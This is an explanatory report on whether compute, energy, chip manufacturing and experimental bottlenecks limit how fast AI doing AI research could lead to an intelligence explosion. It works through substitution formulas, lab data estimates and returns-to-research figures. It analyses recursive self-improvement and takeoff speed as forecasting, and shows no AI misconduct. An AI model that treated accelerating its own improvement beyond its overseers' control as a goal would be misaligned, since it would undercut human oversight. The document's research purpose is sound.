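# Can compute, energy and other finite resources limit how fast AI becomes superhuman?

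## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones again, so quickly that AI soon far surpasses human ability. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His paragraph on the explosion doesn't discuss what resources the design work would consume.

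The reply to Good is that designing a better system is different from building it. A better chip design has no effect until a factory makes the chip, a better training method has to be tested on many chips, and both need electricity and time. Someone can accept Good's argument about design and still expect superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all cognitive work, to arrive only as fast as the physical work allows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that if ideas become harder to find as research advances, the intelligence explosion may not happen even with plenty of chips.

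The two camps disagree less than they once did. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "fast takeoff" as a passage from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) take the explosion seriously but consider that scenario very unlikely, because compute is limited and training a new model takes about three months. The two camps still disagree about whether the passage would take months or many years. Transformative AI, which changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, could arrive well after AI becomes superhuman in some fields. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI keeps getting better at AI research while economic output does not accelerate.

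The companies that build AI say that part of Good's loop already runs inside them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work and does none of it fully autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research compute going to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic compiled its index from internal records such as Slack messages. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence as almost fully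 dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. The closest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Compute and efficiency

Compute means computing work or the chips that do it. Engineers measure the work in operations and the capacity of chips in operations per second. An AI laboratory uses training compute to make the final model, experimental compute to test research ideas (most of which never reach a product), and inference compute to run finished models, some of which now do research.

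Experiments use more compute than the final training runs that produce the models the public sees. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. They found no data on the share that goes to running AI researchers. The division matters because a laboratory might have enough chips to run a vast staff of AI researchers but too few left to test what they propose.

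Better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Algorithmic efficiency, written $A$, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a model takes 100 units of training compute this year and better algorithms allow an equally able model to be trained with 33 next year, $A$ has tripled. A tripling each year is a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year for everything that goes into a model.

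Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a laboratory with the same 100 units of hardware can do next year what would have taken about 300 units this year. If it also expands its hardware 4.2-fold, its effective compute rises to 1,260 units. Davidson and colleagues base their figure for recent progress on these two factors, and round it to a tenfold rise in effective compute each year.

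Multiplying the two numbers relies on an unstated assumption that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues think much of the progress to date has instead helped mainly in very large training runs. In the extreme case, a new method has no benefit until somebody has enough chips to use it. A forecast that multiplies the two numbers may therefore overstate what better software could achieve on a fixed stock of hardware.

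### Growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, is then constant. Effective compute that grows 12.6-fold a year doubles about every 3.3 months. If hardware stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would still grow exponentially, but only 3-fold a year, doubling about every seven and a half months.

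In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next six, the next three, and so on, an infinite number of doublings would fit into two years. No physical process can do that, so such a curve can describe growth only until some limit interrupts it.

A simplified version of the model in Cunningham and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Write

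$$\dot A = c\,A^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\dot A$ is the rate at which efficiency improves, $c$ stands for everything held fixed (chips and human researchers, for instance), and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which that rate rises when $A$ rises by 1%. Dividing by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $c\,A^{\varepsilon-1}$. It falls as $A$ grows if $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and the process fizzles out. At exactly 1 growth is exponential. Above 1 every gain makes the next proportional gain come sooner, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration; their own rough calculation puts AI research short of that point for now.

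For the resource question, a software intelligence explosion means accelerating progress driven by AI doing AI research, with no growth in chips or human researchers. Accelerating progress keeps getting faster, whereas replacing human researchers with AI might only speed progress up once, to a new steady pace several times faster than before. Davidson and colleagues would call that one-time speedup an intelligence explosion if the new pace were high enough, but Cunningham and colleagues keep the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

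Davidson and colleagues treat a thousandfold rise in effective compute as roughly equal to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier language models. Such a jump takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and ten days if it doubles every day. They offer daily doubling as a conceivable upper limit, not a forecast.

### The resource argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the reply to Good runs as follows.

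1. AI progress needs growing physical inputs, such as chips, electricity and the factories that make chips.
2. Those inputs can grow only so fast.
3. Intelligence cannot replace them.
4. Therefore the transition to superhuman AI can go no faster than the inputs allow.

The conclusion that finite resources limit the speed of AI progress gives no figure for that limit, and its implications depend on the figure. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the world's stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If AI progress had to match that growth exactly, a thousandfold increase would take a little under six years. That would rule out an explosion within months but still leave most institutions very little time.

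Testing whether progress needs *growing* inputs would mean holding compute fixed and seeing whether capabilities keep rising. There is no historical example of this, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The closest evidence is an assessment by METR. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main result: since October 2025, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. But training compute was still growing, and METR's statement doesn't cover compute for experiments or for running AI researchers, so faster growth in those could also have contributed. The estimate is also fragile. Lorica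 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included.

The claim that inputs can grow only so fast needs evidence from chip output, construction times, and prices, which rise when an input runs short. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new model takes about three months, producing a large stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. They also expect AI to shorten these times once it does the engineering, so today's figures alone can't establish the claim, which has to hold even when the builders have superhuman help. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but that METR has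 no confidence in this conclusion because it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the work. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot reach a firmer conclusion.

The premises leave out one scarce input, which is people. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that its AI agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A faster chip would do little to speed up an agent that is waiting for a person. If AI comes to work without supervision, this limit disappears and only the physical inputs remain. Past experience with human-led research is therefore an uncertain guide to how much chips and power will limit progress.

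The third premise is false as it stands. In the example above, better ideas replaced 67 units of compute, and laboratories make gains of this kind every year. The defensible version is that, beyond some point, more thinking can't make up for a lack of chips. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to randomly vary the amounts of labor and experimental compute they give research teams. They acknowledge that this is expensive and, as a cheaper option, suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. An earlier attempt to infer the elasticity from price changes was inconclusive.

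### Three ways a resource can bind

"Limit" has several meanings in this debate. A resource can slow growth (a rate limit), stop it at some level (a ceiling), or delay the start of rapid growth (a late start).

Chip manufacturing is a rate limit. Factories can begin producing a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales up to early 2025 that producing as many chips as already exist takes about 12 months. This delay slows each doubling of the chip supply but doesn't prevent further doublings.

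The energy that equipment on Earth can capture puts a ceiling on chip production. Davidson and colleagues estimate that production could expand about 100,000-fold before reaching it. Even if computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and all of the growth came from making more chips, that would take almost ten years. A ceiling can still affect speed indirectly. When growth accelerates, the fastest doublings come last, so a low ceiling stops growth before they happen.

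As an example of a late start, suppose that the first AI able to match top human researchers takes $10^{29}$ operations to train, an illustrative figure from the same paper. The explosion cannot begin until someone can assemble a training run of that size. If the largest feasible run is ten times too small, and training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the start is delayed by about 19 months. Once the model is trained, the chips that trained it can run many copies of it, as can the other chips that the industry bought during the delay. A stock of chips that better software could put to use at once is called a compute overhang. The delay would make the rise that followed steeper by adding to this stock.

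Evidence about one kind of limit can be nearly irrelevant to another. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic has sketched, including one in which energy and chip bottlenecks slow progress. Anthropic considers that future unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. This is evidence against a rate limit that is tightening today, but it has little bearing on a ceiling several orders of magnitude above current levels.

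## When extra AI researchers run short of compute

Suppose an AI laboratory has enough chips to run 100 serious experiments at a time, and each experiment takes a week. With 1,000 researchers, each can test an idea about once every ten weeks. If the laboratory adds AI researchers until it has a million in total but buys no more chips, each will get a turn once every 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. The laboratory will have more ideas, but it won't find out which ones work any faster unless it learns more from each experiment. It will also have somewhat fewer chips for experiments, because the AI researchers need some of them to run.

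A staff of that size would consist of copies of an AI system. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses future AI systems that handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. Once one such system exists, a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a co-author of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, calls the shortage of experimental compute the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, then argues against that objection.

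The objection is that machine learning is an empirical subject. Researchers can't work out which training method will do best by reasoning alone, so they have to run experiments on chips. A larger staff can plan the experiments better, but only until no experiments are wasted. After that, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more experiments.

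### The substitution formula and its cap

Economists describe the trade-off between two inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it reads

$$R=\left[aE^{\rho}+(1-a)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $R$ is effective research effort, $E$ is experimental compute and $L$ is research labor, human or automated. The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The number $\rho$ fixes how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution follows from it as $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Doubling both inputs always doubles $R$. If we measure each input in units of its present amount, then $E$, $L$ and $R$ all start at 1.

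When $\rho$ is negative, a very large $L$ makes $L^{\rho}$ very small. At $\rho=-1$, for instance, a millionfold increase in labor shrinks its term in the brackets to a millionth of what it was. As $L$ grows without limit the term vanishes, which leaves

$$R \to \left(aE^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = a^{1/\rho}E.$$

No amount of labor can push research effort above this cap, although doubling the number of chips would double the cap. At $\rho=0$ the formula becomes $E^{a}L^{1-a}$, which has no cap, and when $\rho$ is above 0, labor can replace compute entirely.

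With $a=0.5$ and compute held fixed, research effort rises by these factors:

| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no cap |

The rows differ little at ten times the labor but enormously at a million times. A laboratory in the early stages of automating its research could therefore see substantial gains and still be unable to tell which row applies to it.

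The caps also depend on $a$, which Davidson calls less important and keeps at 0.5 throughout. At the starting point, $a$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues show that $a$ equals compute's share of spending if a laboratory minimizes its costs, and they cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If compute made up the other two thirds, the caps would fall from 2, 5.7 and 32 to 1.5, 2.8 and 7.6. Even at $\rho=0$, a millionfold increase in labor would raise research effort 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The estimate is only a rough guide to $a$ because it covers final training runs as well as experiments, but it shows that the cap of 32 is sensitive to the value of $a$.

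A cap on research effort limits the rate of progress, but not necessarily tightly. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples each year and the pace of improvement rises in proportion to $R$. With $R$ capped at 5.7, efficiency could still grow about 500-fold in a year, as long as ideas became no harder to find.

### Epoch AI's argument from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* is the usual source for the economic form of the objection. Epoch's earlier work had concluded that a software-only singularity, its term for a software intelligence explosion, was about as likely as not if research needed only researchers. The essay argues that research also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs probably complement each other. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimated an elasticity of substitution between labor and capital of 0.7 in US manufacturing.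 The essay argues that if the elasticity were that low in AI research, the process would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Davidson couldn't find where the tenfold figure came from and tried to reconstruct it. He converted an elasticity of 0.7 to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which gave a top speed of roughly six times today's. (The more precise $\rho=-0.43$ gives five times.) But a top speed doesn't determine how far efficiency can rise, and a few years at five times today's pace would raise it well over tenfold. The tenfold figure also depends on steeply diminishing returns.

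Among the fields of software Epoch AI examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That fits the view that experiments drive progress, although rising investment could have driven both. Epoch AI accepts that the match can't show how far researchers could replace experiments. It also says that decades of programming libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, sped up research only marginally. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup at Anthropic is more than marginal, but it would fit every row of the table above. Epoch AI calls all this evidence low in quality and concludes that a software-only singularity is unlikely "by default", without ruling it out.

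### Davidson's replies

The first of Davidson's seven replies is that $\rho$ is hard to estimate, because confounding causes and poor measurement affect every study of it. This is a reason to trust the manufacturing figure less, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

Davidson also objects to extrapolating the formula so far beyond the data. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labor to capital typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labor by many powers of ten. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, and economists chose it largely because its mathematics is convenient. The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to the cap of 32 that Davidson finds more believable. If the formula fails far from the data, the true limit could be above or below 32.

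He also argues that bottlenecks weaken over time. Most studies measure how output changes within about a year of a change in labor, and studies over longer periods find a $\rho$ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms which suddenly gain workers can't use them well at first, but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganize in this way in days or weeks. It may take them longer, because they would need to run experiments to find out which new way of working is best. As a toy example, he adds that a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers could have them do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, replacing compute completely with labor. But AI researchers themselves run on chips, so this would use more compute than running the network directly.

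Factory studies measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. On the effect of better researchers, Davidson cites a survey, then unpublished, in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. If that is right, raising everyone to the level of the best human researcher would speed up progress by more than the cap of 5.7. A real laboratory would gain less because it already employs many people above the median, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

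The strongest objection to the formula is that $E$ grows as algorithms improve, because the same chips can run more experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given capability. Both inputs double, so $R$ doubles whatever the value of $\rho$, and the cap rises with efficiency. This assumes that the same improvements reduce the compute needed for AI researchers and for experiments by the same proportion. If they do, complementarity no longer prevents an explosion, and the outcome depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

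A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments are useful, and that each one takes a fixed fraction, perhaps 1%, of the compute used in the largest training run. If the best models keep using all the compute available, better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these experiments. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. There is some evidence on both sides.

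Davidson then works backward from a believable top speed to a value of $\rho$. Drawing on conversations with AI researchers, he lists what abundant labor could do: run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early, optimize every layer of the software, and produce much better ideas for new algorithms. Most of these have no counterpart in a washing-machine factory. He considers a top speed below ten times today's implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. With $a=0.5$, a top speed of at least 30 times today's puts $\rho$ between −0.2 and 0. This range depends on his judgment about speed and on the weight given to compute. With that weight at two thirds, the same judgment would put $\rho$ above about −0.12.

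Last, he objects that the formula treats research as only as strong as its weakest link, when there may be several ways to improve AI and only one has to work. A laboratory might, for example, improve the software around a finished model or have its models produce better training data. For the objection to hold, though, a method that needs few experiments would have to keep improving AI well beyond the first few gains.

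Davidson concludes that compute probably won't hold back a software intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point rise 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. If efficiency now triples each year, such a rise requires progress to average about 10.5 times today's pace. In the table, progress reaches that pace at $\rho=-0.2$ only with about 1,000 times today's labor, and at $\rho=-0.4$ it never does. But if efficiency already grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, five times today's pace would be enough, which is possible even with a cap of 5.7.

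### The abacus objection

A reader commenting on Davidson's note criticized the formula itself. The reader imagined a laboratory with today's staff whose only computing equipment is a person with an abacus. Someone there could argue that, because compute and labor are complements, even chips doing $10^{15}$ operations a second would speed up research only about fourfold. That conclusion is absurd, and since the formula treats its two inputs alike, the same reasoning about extra researchers might be just as absurd.

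The formula passes this test if today's laboratory is the starting point, with $a=0.5$ and $\rho=-0.4$. An abacus laboratory with $10^{-16}$ of today's compute then has about $6\times10^{-16}$ of today's research effort, so modern chips would multiply its effort nearly two quadrillion times. The formula gives the absurd answer only if the weight of 0.5 is set at the abacus laboratory, where one more researcher would add almost nothing and compute would have almost all the weight. Laboratories today spend heavily on both chips and leading researchers, which suggests that both are still worth having.

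The history of AI is harder to reconcile with a strongly negative $\rho$. The same reader estimated that in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, experimental compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labor by three or four. On those figures, each researcher now has at least 10,000 times as much compute. If compute and labor have equal weight today and $\rho$ is −0.4, labor would have had only about 2% of the weight in 2012, and doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than 2%. Cost-minimizing laboratories would have spent nearly all their money on compute in 2012 and only half now, yet compute budgets have soared. At $\rho=-0.2$, labor's weight in 2012 would have been about 14%, which is easier to believe.

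Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute removes most of this difficulty, because training runs grew along with the stock of chips. But the reader's other thought experiment still applies, in which a leading laboratory keeps its chips but its staff think ten times more slowly and its best researcher is only as good as the present median. That laboratory would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better and faster researchers stopped at exactly the human level. A defender of the cap has to accept that coincidence or argue that the slower, less able staff would progress almost as fast.

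### Four laboratories, two opposite answers

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, and the first attempt to estimate $\sigma$ for AI laboratories themselves is by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They describe progress in algorithms as

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}R^{\lambda}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant, $\phi$ measures whether earlier progress makes the next discovery easier or harder, and $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many people work in parallel. Once AI can fully replace a human researcher, labor becomes the number of humans plus the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, and the second number rises with $A$. This closes the loop.

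Whether the loop explodes depends on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, it explodes when $\phi+\lambda>1$, which earlier research suggests is possible. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the condition becomes $\phi+(1-a)\lambda>1$, which is harder to meet because only part of research effort grows. If $\sigma$ is below 1, compute caps $R$, and progress can explode only if $\phi$ alone exceeds 1. But if $\phi$ exceeded 1, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

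The exponent $\lambda$ represents a limit that more chips would not remove. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output, while two research teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. For illustration, if $\lambda$ were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort would speed up progress only 5.7-fold.

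Nobody can observe $R$ directly, so Whitfill and Wu infer $\sigma$ from what laboratories buy. Write $w$ for the cost of a researcher and $p$ for the price of a unit of compute. A laboratory that gets its research effort as cheaply as possible will choose

$$\frac{E}{L}=\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{w}{p}\right)^{\sigma}.$$

Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labor. With $\sigma=0.7$, a laboratory uses five times as much compute per researcher, so its spending on compute halves relative to wages. With $\sigma=2$, it uses 100 times as much, so its spending on compute rises tenfold relative to wages. If a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute as compute gets cheaper, it therefore appears to be substituting compute for researchers.

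The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various points between 2014 and 2024. In the baseline specification, $E$ is research compute. The alternative replaces $E$ with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory has enough compute to run, $N = xE/T$, where $T$ is the compute it uses to train its models and $x$ measures how well small experiments substitute for large ones. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from trials a thousandth of full size, $x$ is 1,000. In practice, the alternative specification adds training compute as a control variable. The table gives the estimates of $\sigma$, with standard errors in parentheses.

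| Sample or method | Research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The two main estimates differ sharply. In the first, researchers can readily replace compute, so there is no cap. The second is slightly negative, which the theory doesn't allow, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because they use different prices. The first uses the price of computing, which fell a long way relative to wages. Laboratories bought so much more computing as a result that it looks like a substitute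 for labor. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages over the same years because training runs grew so large, even as laboratories kept buying them.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried, but the estimate with adjusted compute prices is an exception. It is 0.89, which is below 1 rather than above it, though only by about one standard error. With $a=0.5$, it would imply a cap of more than 300 times today's research effort, well inside Davidson's preferred range. In the last row, Whitfill and Wu address the possibility that some hidden change, such as better methods of work, raised both wages and the use of compute. They isolated the part of each laboratory's relative price that follows the general level of skilled wages in its area, and the results hardly changed.

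The dataset has only 27 observations, and its headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or office staff. Reliable wage figures exist only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each laboratory was using in a given year.

Research compute is the variable with the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments that year implies a ratio of 9 to 1, which is 27 times as high, though the two figures may use different definitions of research. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate of $\sigma$ if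 the error were constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

The assumption especially weakens the second specification, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The dependent variable, $E/L$, is then training compute divided by three times the headcount. Training compute is also an explanatory variable, so only headcount is left to explain. The near-zero estimate therefore reflects how hiring moved with prices after controlling for training compute, and it provides no independent information about experiments.

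This also weakens the argument for that specification. Whitfill and Wu reason that if raw compute were the right input, controlling for training compute shouldn't change the estimate. But the control was bound to change the estimate in these data, because they calculated one compute measure from the other. Taken literally, a $\sigma$ of zero would mean that hiring stops helping as soon as experiments are the scarcer input, yet headcounts at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024.

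The study identifies the right disagreement but doesn't settle it. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, judged it inconclusive, and as of September 2026 they cited no later estimate. They add that nobody knows whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow, which is where the two specifications differ.

### Whether small experiments predict large ones

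If trials at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, few laboratories would be short of compute for experiments. Of the compute OpenAI used for experiments and final training runs in 2024, a reported 90% went to experiments, nine times as much as the final runs used. That is enough for nine full-size experiments, 900 at 1% of full size, or 9,000 at 0.1%. In Whitfill and Wu's model, $x$ is how many times smaller than full size a trial can be and still be informative. A constant $x$ doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. Automated researchers might raise $x$ by learning to extrapolate from ever smaller trials, which would relax the compute limit.

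Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. Davidson argues that if these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is evidence against extreme complementarity between researchers and compute, but weaker evidence against moderate complementarity, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for the missing experiments. Leading laboratories may also have run more experiments even though the worldwide number fell.

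A team at the University of Chicago's XLab found evidence on the other side by reviewing the literature on past advances and running some small-scale tests. Henry Josephson described the results in a guest article for Epoch AI. The team found that the largest algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate them. If future advances are similar, a million researchers who could run only small experiments would tend to miss the most important discoveries.

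How well the past pattern predicts this case depends on what caused it. Laboratories that expected a bigger training run every year had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the pattern. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and a vast number of automated researchers would search differently, and might find neglected methods that need less compute or find that few exist.

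### How to measure the limit

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers could learn little more about this question from theory and messy historical data, and should run experiments instead. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each team improves the software. Another is to develop algorithms in small training runs and check how well they work in large ones. They admit that a full check needs a training run as large as the biggest in the industry, which only a few companies can afford.

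Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human staff with AI agents to make such randomized trials cheaper. They also propose a survey of research managers, in which the question about doubling both inputs would help measure duplicated effort. The substitution formula gives exactly 2 for this question, so any lower answer points to a $\lambda$ below 1.

The question about extra researchers alone would reveal little about the cap. With $a=0.5$, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 38% if $\rho$ is −0.4, 40% if it is −0.2 and 41% if it is 0, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these gains. With 100 times the labor, research effort rises 3.9-fold, 6-fold and 10-fold, respectively, and a trial could measure the difference. A laboratory that can't hire 100 times as many people can run the trial with 100 times as many AI agents, though the result would hold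 only for agents as capable as those in the trial.

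## Whether AI software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Even a laboratory that could run every experiment it wanted would face a limit on a fixed stock of chips, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more research. Better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress speeds up if their number grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and fades if it grows more slowly.

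Forethought's report on automated AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a hypothetical laboratory. At first, its chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings last two, three and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts a month and a half. With the same ratio from then on, each doubling would take three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, and slows down if it takes more than twice as many.

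### The law of motion

Whitfill and Wu's equation for progress in algorithms, which goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in 1995, describes the same process. With their $\phi$ written as $1-\beta$, it reads

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

As before, $R$ is research effort and $\lambda$ allows for duplicated work. This version omits a constant that only sets the units. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the proportional growth rate, $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. With research effort fixed and $\beta=0.5$, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%.

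Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that their number, and with it $R$, grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate $g$ is then proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}=A^{\beta(r-1)},\qquad r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}.$$

The ratio $r$ measures returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

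With $\beta=0.5$, ten doublings of efficiency, a rise of about a thousandfold, double the growth rate if $r$ is 1.2, since $2^{10\times0.5\times0.2}=2$. If $r$ is 0.7, the growth rate falls to about a third. The time taken differs less than the final growth rates do. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take seven and a half months at $r=1.2$ and not quite 17 months at $r=0.7$. The gap becomes much larger only later. At $r=1.2$ the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 15 months, while at $r=0.7$ the twentieth doubling alone takes more than seven months.

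So $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Eth and Davidson leave out duplicated work, which means setting $\lambda$ to 1. At $r=0.7$, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, compared with 11% in the example above. Progress can still be very fast by ordinary standards while it is slowing. If the first doubling took one month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year.

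### What past research suggests about r

Human research should follow the same equation, so we can use its history to estimate $r$ before AI does the work alone. When efficiency grows at a constant rate, the equation implies that $r$ equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Eth and Davidson's roughest estimate, the median family of computer algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets, while the number of programmers and computer-science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. This gives an $r$ of 4.

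Eth and Davidson rely mainly on more careful estimates by Epoch AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates, including one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | Range, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
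| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | 4 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the ranges for chess and image recognition include 1. The estimates generally count only the number of researchers as an input, ignoring their quality and how many chips they had. The estimates for image recognition and language models concern the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems a laboratory can use as researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

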